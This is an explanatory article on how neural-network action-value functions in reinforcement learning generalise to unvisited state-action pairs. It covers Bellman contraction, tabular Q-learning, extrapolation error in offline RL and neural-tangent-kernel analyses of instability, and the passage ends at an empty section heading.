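# How neural-network value functions generalise to state-action pairs never visited, and why they must

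## Value functions, tables and networks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from rewards instead of examples of correct behaviour. Many of its methods centre on an action-value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. For a small problem, this function can be a table with one number for every state-action pair (a situation and an action the agent could take in it). For a large problem, it is usually a neural network, which computes each number from a limited set of weights.

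A table's entries for state-action pairs the agent has never tried stay unchanged. A network uses the same weights for every pair, so each correction at a visited pair also shifts its values at unvisited ones, and later corrections build on the shifted values. This spread is called generalisation, whether or not the resulting values are accurate. Reinforcement learning could not work without it on problems too big for a table, but it also causes errors that can grow during training.

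### A corridor with an exit

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3, with an exit beyond square 3. Each square is a state with two actions, left and right. Stepping right from square 3 takes the agent through the exit, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives 0, and stepping left from square 1 leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward is worth now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

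A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and Q(s, a) is always defined for a particular policy. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following that policy from then on. Under the policy "always go right", Q(2, right) is 0.9, because the exit comes one step after the move. Under "always go left", it is 0, because the agent steps to square 3, then turns round and never reaches the exit. The optimal function Q∗ gives the values under the best possible policy. An agent that has Q∗ can act optimally by taking the action with the largest value in each state, which is called the greedy policy.

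Q∗ satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the expectation over random outcomes (the corridor has none). The value of a pair is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. For example, stepping left from square 2 leads to square 1, where the best action has value 0.81, so Q∗(2, left) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

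The right-hand side of the equation is also a recipe. Feed it any guess Q and it produces a new function, TQ, where T is the Bellman operator. Value iteration applies T to all pairs at once, again and again. Starting from zeros in the corridor, it gives this:

| Pair | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, left) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| (1, right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
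| (2, left) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| (2, right) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (3, left) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (3, right) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest error | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 |

The largest error falls by a factor of 0.9 per sweep until it vanishes. This is no accident of the corridor, and Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, give the reason in a few lines. Apply T to two arbitrary functions Q₁ and Q₂ and compare the results at one pair. The rewards are the same, so they cancel, which leaves

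|TQ₁(s, a) − TQ₂(s, a)| = γ |E[ maxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q₂(s′, a′) ]|

The maxima of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest gap between matching entries, and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. So the right-hand side is at most γ times the largest gap between Q₁ and Q₂ anywhere. This holds at every pair, so T is a contraction in the maximum norm, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two functions to at most γ times its previous size. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T leaves exactly one function unchanged, Q∗, and repeated application of T converges to it from any start. After k sweeps the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial value. With γ = 0.99 this bound shrinks slowly, taking about 69 sweeps to halve.

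This argument concerns the largest error over all pairs. A small average error is not enough, because a maximum can select the one entry that is badly wrong. The proof also shows that no entry of Q∗ can exceed, in absolute value, the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, so any learned value beyond this bound is wrong, whatever the data. In the corridor, the bound is 10.

### Learning the table from experience

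Value iteration needs to know in advance where each action leads and what it pays. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in a 1989 thesis, does without that knowledge. The agent acts, observes a transition (s, a, r, s′), and adjusts a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the target, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards it.

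Suppose all six entries start at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent walks right three times. The first two steps change nothing, because both the reward and the values at the next square are 0. The third step has a target of 1 and moves Q(3, right) from 0 to 0.5. On a second walk, the step from square 2 again pays nothing, but the best value at square 3 is now 0.5. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the new entry is

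Q(2, right) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225

The true value is 0.9. Further walks close the gap, and the effect of the exit reward travels back one square per walk.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that this procedure converges to Q∗ with probability 1 in any finite problem with bounded rewards, provided the learning rates meet two conditions. For every state-action pair, the rates used on visits to that pair must have an infinite sum, and their squares must have a finite sum. The finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough to average out chance. Regehr and Ayoub point out that, since no rate exceeds 1, an infinite sum takes infinitely many visits, so the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan conceded that this may look like a strong demand, but replied that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

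Watkins and Dayan's proof shows what happens when the condition fails. It treats each transition as a card, stacked in the order in which the agent collected them, with the initial table on the bottom card. To replay a pair, the player searches down from the top for a matching card and accepts it with probability α, the rate used on that visit, or else keeps searching. An accepted card gives its recorded reward and moves the player to its recorded next state, with only the cards beneath it still in play. If no card is accepted, the game ends with the pair's initial value, so a pair that was never visited keeps that value. The current Q-learning table holds exactly the optimal values of this card game. As the deck fills up with every pair, the game comes to resemble the real problem, and its values approach the real ones.

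The chance of reaching the bottom card is the weight still on the initial value. A learning rate of 1/(n + 1) on the nth visit satisfies both halves of the condition and makes that weight 1/(n + 1) after n visits, or a hundredth after 99. With no visits the weight is 1, so the entry for an unvisited pair stays at its initial value however long training runs.

Suppose the programmer had initialised Q(2, left) to 5 and the agent only ever walks right. After a million walks the entry is still 5, although its true value is 0.729. Because the target for (1, right) takes the maximum over both actions at square 2, Q(1, right) settles near 4.5 instead of 0.81. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) describes this in terms of contraction. It analyses the average effect of a tabular update when transitions arrive with fixed frequencies. The average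 update is a contraction if every pair has a frequency above zero and the learning rate is not too large, but a single pair with frequency zero is enough to break this. Two tables that differ only at that pair's entry still differ there by the same amount after the update. A table with gaps in its data does not diverge, but its final values depend on its initial values.

### Replacing the table with parameters

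Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. At a billion entries a second, a single pass through a table of them would take some three thousand years, and a problem with camera images or joint angles as states is worse. Visiting every pair once is out of the question, let alone visiting each one endlessly. Function approximation computes the values from a limited list of parameters θ instead, and for a neural network these are its weights. The function is now Q(s, a; θ), and learning changes θ:

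θ ← θ + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the target minus the current estimate. The gradient ∇Q(s, a; θ) gives the rate at which the estimate changes as each parameter increases. The rule therefore changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the estimate, in the direction that moves the estimate closer to the target. It treats the target as a constant, although the target also depends on θ.

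The tabular rule is a special case, as Achiam and colleagues note. If θ contains one parameter per pair, Q(s, a; θ) is the parameter for (s, a), and its gradient is 1 for that parameter and 0 for all the others. The update then adds α times the error to that entry and leaves the rest unchanged, which is the Q-learning rule above with its terms rearranged. In a network, nearly every weight influences nearly every output, so an update at (s, a) generally changes the values of other pairs too. Watkins and Dayan assumed a look-up table because Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations.

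The best-known method of this kind is the deep Q-network (DQN). In 2015, researchers at DeepMind used it to reach roughly the level of a professional human tester across 49 Atari games. The network takes the screen as input and produces one value for each possible action.

### The working parts of deep Q-learning

DQN and its relatives combine several ideas, some of them much older than deep learning. The oldest is bootstrapping, which the corridor example used. The target for (2, right) was 0.45 because it included an unfinished estimate for (3, right). The alternative is to wait for the episode to end and train towards the rewards that actually arrived. This is slower and gives noisier targets, but errors in the estimates for other pairs cannot affect the targets.

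Q-learning is also off-policy: it learns the value of one policy from data gathered by another. Because of the maximum in the target, it estimates the value of acting greedily from s′ onwards, whatever the agent that collected the data did next. The values of walking straight out of the corridor could therefore be learned from data gathered by someone wandering it at random.

This makes a replay buffer possible. The buffer stores past transitions, and each training step draws a random batch from it. Each transition can therefore be used in many updates, and consecutive transitions are usually spread across different batches, but the buffer adds no new state-action pairs. Watkins and Dayan had already considered reusing remembered episodes, and observed that it biases the result towards the sample the agent collected.

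Because the target depends on θ, every update also changes the target. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, lists this among the causes of instability. The usual remedy is a target network, a second copy of the weights that is used only to compute targets and is either refreshed periodically or moved slowly towards the first copy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of DQN with two nested loops. The inner loop takes many gradient steps while the target network and the buffer stay fixed, and the outer loop then refreshes both.

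Fitted Q-iteration is a cleaner form of the same two-loop scheme. It freezes the current function, computes a target for every transition in the dataset, fits a new function to those targets by regression, and repeats. With a table and enough data on every state-action pair, this amounts to value iteration. With a network, the regression constrains the new function only at the pairs in the dataset, and its values at all other pairs are a by-product of the fit.

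A program can easily find the maximum over two or eighteen actions by evaluating each one, but it can't list every motor command for a robot arm, because the commands are continuous. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output an action for each state, and adjust it towards actions to which the value network, the critic, assigns high values. The critic's target then uses the value of the actor's action instead of the maximum.

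Offline reinforcement learning applies these methods to a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of an older controller, and the agent cannot try actions for itself. An agent that can still act will eventually take an action it overrates, and the low reward will lower the estimate, but an offline agent never gets this correction. *CoupVisor* (2026), whose policies for the bluffing card game Coup come entirely from simulator logs, describes the typical failure as a learned policy that proposes actions missing from the data.

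## Why unvisited pairs must be given a value

The claim that a value function cannot avoid unvisited pairs can mean three things. The first is that an agent cannot visit every pair, which is true only in large problems. The second is that a learning algorithm has to use values for pairs the agent has not visited, though how often it does so depends partly on its design. The third is that no amount of data about visited pairs can determine the values of unvisited ones, which is true even in a problem with two actions.

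### Too many pairs to visit

Some problems are small enough for a table. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* mentions two standard exercises, one with 16 states and one with 500, and in these an agent can try every action in every state many times over. An Atari game is far larger. DQN takes four consecutive frames as its state, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. It first shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels, a step that *Frame skipping and preprocessing for deep Q networks on Atari 2600 games* (2016) describes in detail. With 256 grey levels per pixel, the number of possible inputs is

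256^(84 × 84 × 4) = 256^28,224 ≈ 10^67,970

The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

This count exaggerates the difficulty, since nearly all of those inputs are noise that no game would display. The console's memory sets a tighter limit. It holds only 128 bytes, as *Playing Atari on RAM with Deep Q-learning* notes, so it has 2^1,024 possible contents, or about 10³⁰⁸. Most of these never come up in play, but the ones that do are still too many to visit. The wall in the game Breakout has 108 bricks, each either present or gone, so the bricks alone allow about 3 × 10³² patterns. Even if only one in a billion billion of these could occur, that would leave 3 × 10¹⁴, about six million times the 50 million frames the 2015 DQN agents trained on for each game.

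The more actions an agent can choose from, the more pairs it leaves unvisited. The Atari joystick allows up to 18 actions, so an agent that passes through a state once can leave 17 pairs unvisited. With continuous actions, an exact pair almost never recurs. Suppose a robot arm has six motors, and each accepts any torque between −1 and 1. Even a grid of ten settings per motor gives a million actions in every state. If torques are instead drawn at random from the continuous range, the chance that two coincide exactly is zero. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call such action spaces impossible to sample exhaustively.

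An agent in a large problem spends most of its time at state-action pairs it has never visited, and it can estimate their values only from experience with other pairs.

### Where learning uses the unvisited pairs

The values of unvisited pairs matter because two steps of the algorithms in the previous section use them.

The greedy policy compares all the actions in a state, so every action must have a value, whether or not the agent has tried it. If an agent compared only the actions it had already tried in exactly the same state, it would repeat its previous action in any Atari state it had visited once, and it would have nothing to compare in a new state.

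The target also uses values of unvisited pairs. Its maximum runs over all actions at the next state, including those never taken there, and in an actor-critic method the actor may likewise choose an action that isn't in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that these unfamiliar actions cause trouble during training on a fixed dataset. Every state that enters a target comes from the data, so unfamiliar states cause trouble only later, when the agent acts.

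The tutorial describes these uses as counterfactual queries, which ask what would happen if the agent did something other than what the data record. It argues that offline learning needs them because a policy can only beat the one that collected the data by acting differently. That is true of whole sequences of actions, but a new sequence can consist entirely of recorded steps. If one recorded route runs from A through B to C and another from D through B to E, the data contain every step of the route from A through B to E.

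Unvisited pairs can enter the targets even when coverage is good. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose an old policy goes left from the start to a state L, and left again there. A new policy goes right from the start to a state R, and right again there. The replay buffer holds all four pairs, so it covers everything that either policy does. Now the algorithm learns the values of the new policy, which goes right in every state. The target for the old step from the start to L is then the reward plus γ Q(L, right), even though the pair (L, right) has never been visited.

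The missing value, Q(L, right), matters even though the new policy never reaches L, because the target for Q(start, left) depends on it. The agent compares Q(start, left) with Q(start, right) to decide whether going left at the start would be an improvement. If Q(L, right) is far too high, the agent goes back to L for no good reason. Voelcker and colleagues point out that low error on the pairs in the buffer does not guarantee low error on pairs like (L, right), and measured larger errors on such pairs in a simulated walking task. Further experience does not reliably supply the missing data, since a new policy may seldom return to the states that an old one visited.

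### A table's default guesses

A table would use its initial value for (L, right). Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, on a fixed dataset, tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values of a slightly different problem. In that problem, each visited pair leads to its next states with the frequencies found in the dataset, and each unvisited pair ends the episode with its initial value as the reward, as in Watkins and Dayan's card game. Starting the table at 0 or 5 therefore amounts to assuming that every untried action ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 5, and the data support neither assumption.

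When an agent chooses its own actions, the default value of unvisited pairs can determine what it learns. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) considers a single state with two actions, where left gives a reward of 0.1 and right gives 1. If both entries start at 0, a greedy agent picks its first action at random. The reward raises that action's entry above 0, so the agent repeats it for ever. Half the time, it therefore never gets more than 0.1. If both entries start at 2, the first reward lowers the entry for the action it tried, so the agent switches to the other. After a few tries it settles on right.

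The high default helps only an agent that can test it. If an offline agent starts with the same table and its data contain only the action right, the entry for right falls towards 1 while the entry for left stays at 2. The greedy policy then picks left, the worse action. A default of zero would have been better here, because the policy would have picked right.

Leaving an unvisited pair's entry blank still gives the pair a value in effect, because the agent has to act and needs a rule for handling blanks. If it skips blanks, it behaves as though all untried actions had the lowest possible value, and if it tries blanks first, as though they had the highest.

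Declining to generalise also makes an assumption, usually a poor one, that state-action pairs are unrelated. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes this point about uncertainty in tabular methods, which treat every unvisited state as entirely novel, however much it resembles the visited ones. Tabular values have the same problem. An agent may have seen a Breakout screen a thousand times, but if one pixel is a shade lighter, the table returns its default value.

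A network also has default values, but training it on some inputs can change its outputs for others. Rashid and colleagues initialised ten networks with outputs around 3 and trained them all on the same data points. Away from those points, the outputs did not stay near 3 and varied widely between networks.

### Two worlds with the same data

Neither more data nor a better method can guarantee the right value for an unvisited pair, as a very small problem shows. In this problem, an agent in a single state chooses once between actions a and b. Action a always gives a reward of 0.5, while action b gives 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. If the dataset comes from someone who only ever took a, it is the same list of 0.5s in both worlds.

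Any rule that turns data into a decision must therefore behave identically in the two worlds. Let p be the probability that the rule chooses b. If the rule is deterministic, p is 0 or 1.

- In the world where b pays 1, the best possible reward is 1. The rule earns 0.5(1 − p) + p on average, so it loses 0.5(1 − p).
- In the world where b pays 0, the best possible reward is 0.5. The rule earns 0.5(1 − p), so it loses 0.5p.

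The two losses add up to 0.5 whatever p is, so at least one is 0.25 or more. No rule can therefore guarantee a loss below 0.25, and tossing a fair coin gives exactly 0.25 in both worlds. Any value a method assigns to b is also off by at least 0.5 in one of the worlds.

This argument holds for a list of any length, so a million more observations of a would not help. It also holds whether the rule uses a table, a network or anything else.

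The argument concerns the worst case. Someone who knew that b gives a reward of 1 in nine out of ten problems of this kind should choose b, and would lose only 0.05 on average. But that knowledge could not come from the list of 0.5s. An agent that can act could instead try b once, losing at most 0.5. The difficulty is therefore greatest offline, but it remains online because an agent can test only a tiny share of the pairs in a large problem.

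Learning is possible in practice because of an assumption about how pairs resemble each other. Suppose the two actions are neighbouring settings on a dial, and the reward changes by at most 0.1 from one setting to the next. Then the reward for b is between 0.4 and 0.6, which rules out both of the worlds above, and an agent that sticks with a loses at most 0.1. We can now infer a good deal about b from the data, but only because of the limit on how fast the reward can change, and no number of observations of a could confirm that limit.

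When the assumption fits the problem, the benefit can be large. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, studied a two-joint arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. They trained networks with the shoulder at four positions, a quarter turn apart, and tested them all round the circle. Rotating the whole scene does not change the value of any action, so the true values are symmetric. They trained the networks to copy values that were deliberately too low, though still highest for the best action at the training positions. When these values respected the symmetry, the arm did nearly as well as possible at new positions, even with values too low by ten times the largest achievable return. When the values broke the symmetry, the arm never did better than it had with symmetric values, and it got worse as they lowered the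 values further. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks and under certain conditions, a symmetric function can generalise perfectly however low its values are.

Sutton's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1995) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Sutton succeeded on all the simple control tasks where other researchers had reported failures with function approximation. His approximator spread each correction mainly to nearby inputs, while most of theirs spread it across the whole input space. But he also learned online while they learned offline, so the comparison does not show how much the approximator contributed.

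Theorists state such assumptions explicitly. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) divides them into assumptions about which functions the approximator can represent and assumptions about how well the data cover the pairs that matter. It also reports proofs that without coverage, even strong assumptions about representation are not enough.

### What an algorithm can avoid

An algorithm can avoid using unvisited pairs in its targets. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of methods that compute targets only from actions in the dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues keep the policy itself close to the data, and show that in a finite problem without randomness this can remove the error from missing pairs entirely. In the two-world problem, such a method always chooses a. It loses nothing if b gives a reward of 0, but if b gives a reward of 1, it loses 0.5 and the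 loss goes undetected. That may be the right trade for a hospital, but it still involves a choice about how to treat b.

An algorithm can also trust its values less at unvisited pairs than at others. Offline, it can subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of visits n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n when the values are stored in a table, as Che describes. Online, it can add a bonus that shrinks in a similar way, which makes the agent try neglected actions. Rashid and colleagues compute this bonus outside the network so that generalisation cannot reduce it. Both methods need a count of visits, but *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that in a large problem the exact count is zero almost everywhere. It uses a generalised count instead, which is higher for states that share features with visited ones. A state the agent has never met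 can then have a high count and a small bonus, which is justified only if those features capture what matters for reward.

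## How one update changes values elsewhere

A network's value for an unvisited state-action pair depends on its initial weights and on all its updates at other pairs. A model with a single weight is enough to show how those updates change that value.

Suppose the value of each pair is w times a fixed number, the pair's feature. Pair A has feature 1, pair B has feature 2, and w starts at 1, so A's value is 1 and B's is 2. The agent visits A, where the target is 2. The error is 2 − 1 = 1, and the gradient at A is simply A's feature, 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

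w ← 1 + 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.1

The update moves A's value from 1 to 1.1 and B's from 2 to 2.2, twice as large a change, although the agent has never visited B. If the agent keeps visiting A and the target stays at 2, w settles at 2 and B's value at 4.

This works well if B really is worth twice as much as A, because the agent learns B's value without visiting it. If B is worth 0, each visit to A makes the estimate for B worse, and no observation of A could reveal the error. The sign of the feature also sets the direction of the change, so the estimate for a pair with feature −1 would fall whenever A's rose. The estimate for a pair with feature 0 would not change.

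The side effect matters most when B comes right after A, because A's target then depends on B's value. Suppose the step from A to B gives a reward of 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9. The target for A is 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2, as before, but the update raises it to 0.2 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 2.18. The estimate for A rises by only 0.1, so the error grows from 1 to 1.08. If the agent never visits B, repeating the update makes both values grow without limit.

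### The kernel

A network has thousands or millions of weights in place of w, and its gradient at a pair is a list with one entry per weight. An update at a visited pair (s, a) with error δ moves each weight by α × δ × that weight's entry in the gradient at (s, a). To find the effect on some other pair (s̄, ā), multiply each weight's movement by its entry in the gradient at (s̄, ā), and add up the results:

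change in Q(s̄, ā) ≈ α × k(s̄, ā; s, a) × δ

where k(s̄, ā; s, a) = ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)

The inner product k is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. In the one-weight model, k(B, A) is 2 × 1 = 2, and the formula gives a change of 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 in B's value, as above. The formula is exact for that model, but for a network it holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move.

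Achiam and colleagues average this change over the replay buffer and write it for all pairs at once:

new Q ≈ Q + α K D (TQ − Q)

Q is now a list of the values of every pair, and T is the Bellman operator. K is a matrix holding the kernel for every two pairs, and D holds ρ, each pair's share of the buffer. The formula is easiest to read from the right. TQ − Q is the list of errors at all pairs, visited or not. D multiplies each error by the pair's share of the buffer, so errors at unvisited pairs become zero. K then spreads the remaining errors over all the pairs. An unvisited pair's value therefore changes only through the errors at visited pairs.

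Deep Q-learning combines function approximation (K), off-policy data (D) and bootstrapping (T). Researchers call this combination the deadly triad because it can make values diverge. Since the factors multiply, whether one is harmful depends on the other two. In the one-weight model, the entry of 2 between A and B was harmful only because the data lacked B and A's target included B's value.

In *Deep Q-learning*, Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2022) write the same relation as two continuous-time equations, one for a pair and one for the best pair that follows it. Together they imply that the error at the first pair changes in proportion to γ k(next, pair) − k(pair, pair). With the numbers above, that is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, which a learning rate of 0.1 scales to the growth of 0.08 in the example. An update therefore reduces the error at its own pair only if it changes that pair's value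 more than it changes the discounted value of the next pair.

### How little spread a guarantee allows

To find out when the update is safe, Achiam and colleagues first leave out K and D, then add them back one at a time.

Without K and D, every value moves a fraction α of the way to its target. Each update then multiplies the largest gap between any two value functions by at most 1 − (1 − γ)α, so repeated updates converge to Q∗. Adding D back gives the average update of a table, which is no longer a contraction if even one state-action pair is missing from the data. Adding K back as a fixed matrix gives exactly the average update of a linear model, whose values are weighted sums of fixed features, as in the one-weight example.

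The condition for this last case comes from tracking a single pair, i. Take two value functions whose largest gap anywhere is M, and apply the update to both. Pair i's own correction shrinks the gap there by (1 − γ)αKᵢᵢρᵢM. Every other pair j can widen it, because the two functions may disagree by M about the estimate at j and by γM about the target at j. At worst, these disagreements add up to (1 + γ)α|Kᵢⱼ|ρⱼM. The update is therefore a contraction if αKᵢᵢρᵢ is below 1 and, at every pair i,

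(1 + γ) × (sum of |Kᵢⱼ| ρⱼ over all j ≠ i) < (1 − γ) × Kᵢᵢ ρᵢ

(Achiam and colleagues allow the two sides to be equal, but at equality the shrinking factor in their proof is 1, which guarantees nothing.)

With a discount factor of 0.99, the off-diagonal terms, weighted by the data, can total at most 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5%, of the diagonal one. If there are 1,000 pairs, all visited equally often and with equal diagonal entries, the average off-diagonal entry must be below about five millionths of the diagonal one. A discount factor of 0.9 raises the limit on the total to about 5%. If the data lack any pair, the right-hand side is 0 for that pair and the condition fails. The condition therefore covers only learners that have data on every pair and for which updating one pair barely changes the values of others.

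Learning can succeed even when the condition is not met. The proof takes absolute values, as if all the influences from other pairs pushed in the same harmful direction, but in practice many of them cancel or help. It also considers every possible table of values, including tables that the model cannot represent. Suppose A and B in the one-weight model each make up half the data, and both end the episode, A with a reward of 2 and B with a reward of 4. The off-diagonal term for A is twice the diagonal one, about four hundred times the limit. Yet with a small learning rate, w converges to 2 from any start, and both values come out exactly right. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive and doubt that it explains why linear methods succeed as often as they do. They use it as a rough guide that larger off-diagonal entries make stable learning less likely.

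In a real network, both K and the data change at every step. Achiam and colleagues prove that a series of different contractions still converges if they all leave the same function unchanged, but they think a practical network's updates are unlikely to be contractions.

The formula suggests four ways for deep Q-learning to go wrong. With a very large learning rate, the approximation breaks down and the values change in ways that have little to do with the errors. A somewhat smaller rate can still overshoot. In the one-weight model, B's diagonal entry is 4, so an update at B with a rate of 0.6 multiplies the error there by 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4. Over-generalisation occurs when the off-diagonal entries are large. Extrapolation error occurs when pairs are missing from the data. Updates to other pairs then determine their values, and targets that use those values spread the mistakes further.

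Over-generalisation makes extrapolation error much worse. When a network generalises strongly, updates that raise the values of visited pairs also raise the values of missing pairs. The targets that use the missing pairs then rise, and training towards those targets raises the visited values again. A network that hardly generalises leaves missing pairs close to their initial values, so the targets that use them are wrong but steady.

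### What real networks do

Achiam and colleagues measured the kernel in newly initialised networks of the kind used to control simulated robots, and compared its average off-diagonal entry with its average diagonal entry. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units. For each of three robots, the researchers collected 1,000 state-action pairs by running every motor at full power in a random direction.

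Greater depth increased this ratio and reduced the diagonal entries, while greater width increased the diagonal entries and had no clear effect on the ratio. The activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input, also mattered. ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into 0, commonly had the largest diagonal entries and the largest ratios, so ReLU networks should learn fast and generalise aggressively. Sine units had large diagonal entries and small off-diagonal ones.

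The stability argument therefore favours sine networks, and in training they did move the values more nearly in the intended direction. But with TD3, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, they generally performed worse than ReLU networks, perhaps because the researchers kept settings that others had tuned for ReLU. Sine units did help PreQN, the researchers' own algorithm, which cancels the kernel's effect within each batch.

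The kernel at the start of training is a poor guide to later stages, but there is evidence of large side effects there too. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study churn, the change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the batch. They express it as the kernel times the error, as above. They cite a finding by Tom Schaul and colleagues that, throughout training in a common variant of DQN, a single update changes the greedy action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer. A batch usually holds a few dozen transitions and the buffer can hold a million, so nearly all of the affected states were outside the batch.

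The values can also settle at the wrong numbers without diverging. Andrews, Dibek and Palyutina (2020), in *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines*, trained a standard DQN on two problems small enough to solve exactly by value iteration. It did well on a maze of slippery ice. On a traffic light with two queues of at most five cars, it was still choosing badly after a million steps. When the queue with the green light is empty and one car waits in the other, the true value of switching is −1,431 and that of waiting is −1,438, so switching is slightly better. The network estimated the value of waiting at −775 and chose to wait. The overall distance between its estimates and the true values shrank for about 125,000 steps and then grew.

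Andrews and colleagues then followed one pair through 200 updates halfway through training. When the batch contained the pair and the target was about 10 above the estimate, the value rose by 0.07 on average. When the target was about 300 below, the value fell by only 0.10, whereas a table would have made this correction about thirty times as large as the first. The researchers consider this shortfall the main reason the values stayed wrong. The kernel may not be the cause, though. DQN programs commonly clip errors, so that an error of 300 produces no larger a gradient than an error of 10, and this alone would produce much the same pattern. Updates without the pair in the batch moved its value up and down, with an average change near zero.

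### Too little spread

A network still needs some generalisation. Andrews and colleagues call a nearly diagonal kernel a "double-edged sword", because a network whose updates never spread to other state-action pairs is just a table and must visit every pair. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis, similarly treats some generalisation between states as necessary in large problems, and excessive influence of one state on others as a source of instability.

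Deep Q-learning may generalise too little. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained networks on three Atari games and measured how much each update reduced the error at frames shortly before and after the one it used. When the targets came from an already trained network and stayed fixed, the error fell at neighbouring frames too, especially within about ten steps. With ordinary bootstrapped targets, the improvement was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. With two of the four optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), the error there rose slightly.

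To test whether bootstrapping was responsible, Bengio and colleagues varied how much the targets relied on it, from one-step targets to nearly the full observed return. The less the targets relied on estimates, the more alike the gradients at neighbouring frames became. They conclude that bootstrapping pushes networks towards memorising individual states. This fits the formula, because if a target keeps moving, a correction that helps a neighbour now may hurt it later. The evidence from their other experiments is weaker. In image classifiers, a smaller kernel was associated with better performance on new images, with a correlation above 0.9. In value-based agents, a larger kernel tended to accompany better performance, but the relation was too weak to show a clear trend.

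So spread can make learning unstable, but it is also the reason for using a network. An update helps an unvisited pair when the kernel is large between pairs whose true values move together and small between all others. The average size of the off-diagonal entries does not show whether the kernel has this pattern.

### The limit of infinite width

Following the formula through many updates is hard because the kernel keeps changing. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, however, the kernel becomes constant, and the values can be worked out exactly. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, do this for training on a series of different batches with a frozen target network, which is close to how DQN works. If a batch contains only pair A, their solution for any pair x reduces to

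change in Q(x) = [k(x, A) / k(A, A)] × (1 − e^(−k(A, A) t)) × (error at A)

where t is the training time spent on the batch. The middle factor rises from 0 to 1 and gives the share of A's error that training has removed. The ratio in square brackets sets how much of A's correction passes to x. In the one-weight model this ratio is 2 for B, so when A's value has risen by 1, B's has risen by 2, from 2 to 4. For larger batches, a matrix of kernel entries replaces k(A, A), so that overlapping corrections are not counted twice.

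The order of the batches matters even when the kernel is constant. Suppose A and B in the one-weight model both have a target of 2. Fitting A and then B leaves w at 1 and A's value at 1. Fitting B and then A leaves w at 2 and B's value at 4. In both cases, fitting the second pair moves the first away from its target.

St-Arnaud and colleagues tested the solution in place of a network on a small grid puzzle where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. The training error jumped whenever they added new experience, then quickly fell back to near zero. This shows a good fit to the targets, which does not make the values right at unvisited pairs.

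A second experiment is more relevant to unvisited pairs. Because the predicted value is an explicit formula, an optimisation program can search all valid states and actions, including those the agent has never tried, for the highest or lowest prediction. The agent then checks the reward for that pair and, if the prediction was badly off, adds the pair to its data. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8 × 8 grid, the search raised DQN's average score from 0.0 to 0.10, and raised the score of a variant that picks actions more randomly from 0.74 to 1.02. The test used one small puzzle without randomness, and the search needs a mathematical description of every valid state. An infinitely wide network also cannot change its kernel to suit the problem, so the similarity between pairs is fixed before training.

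### Spread across actions

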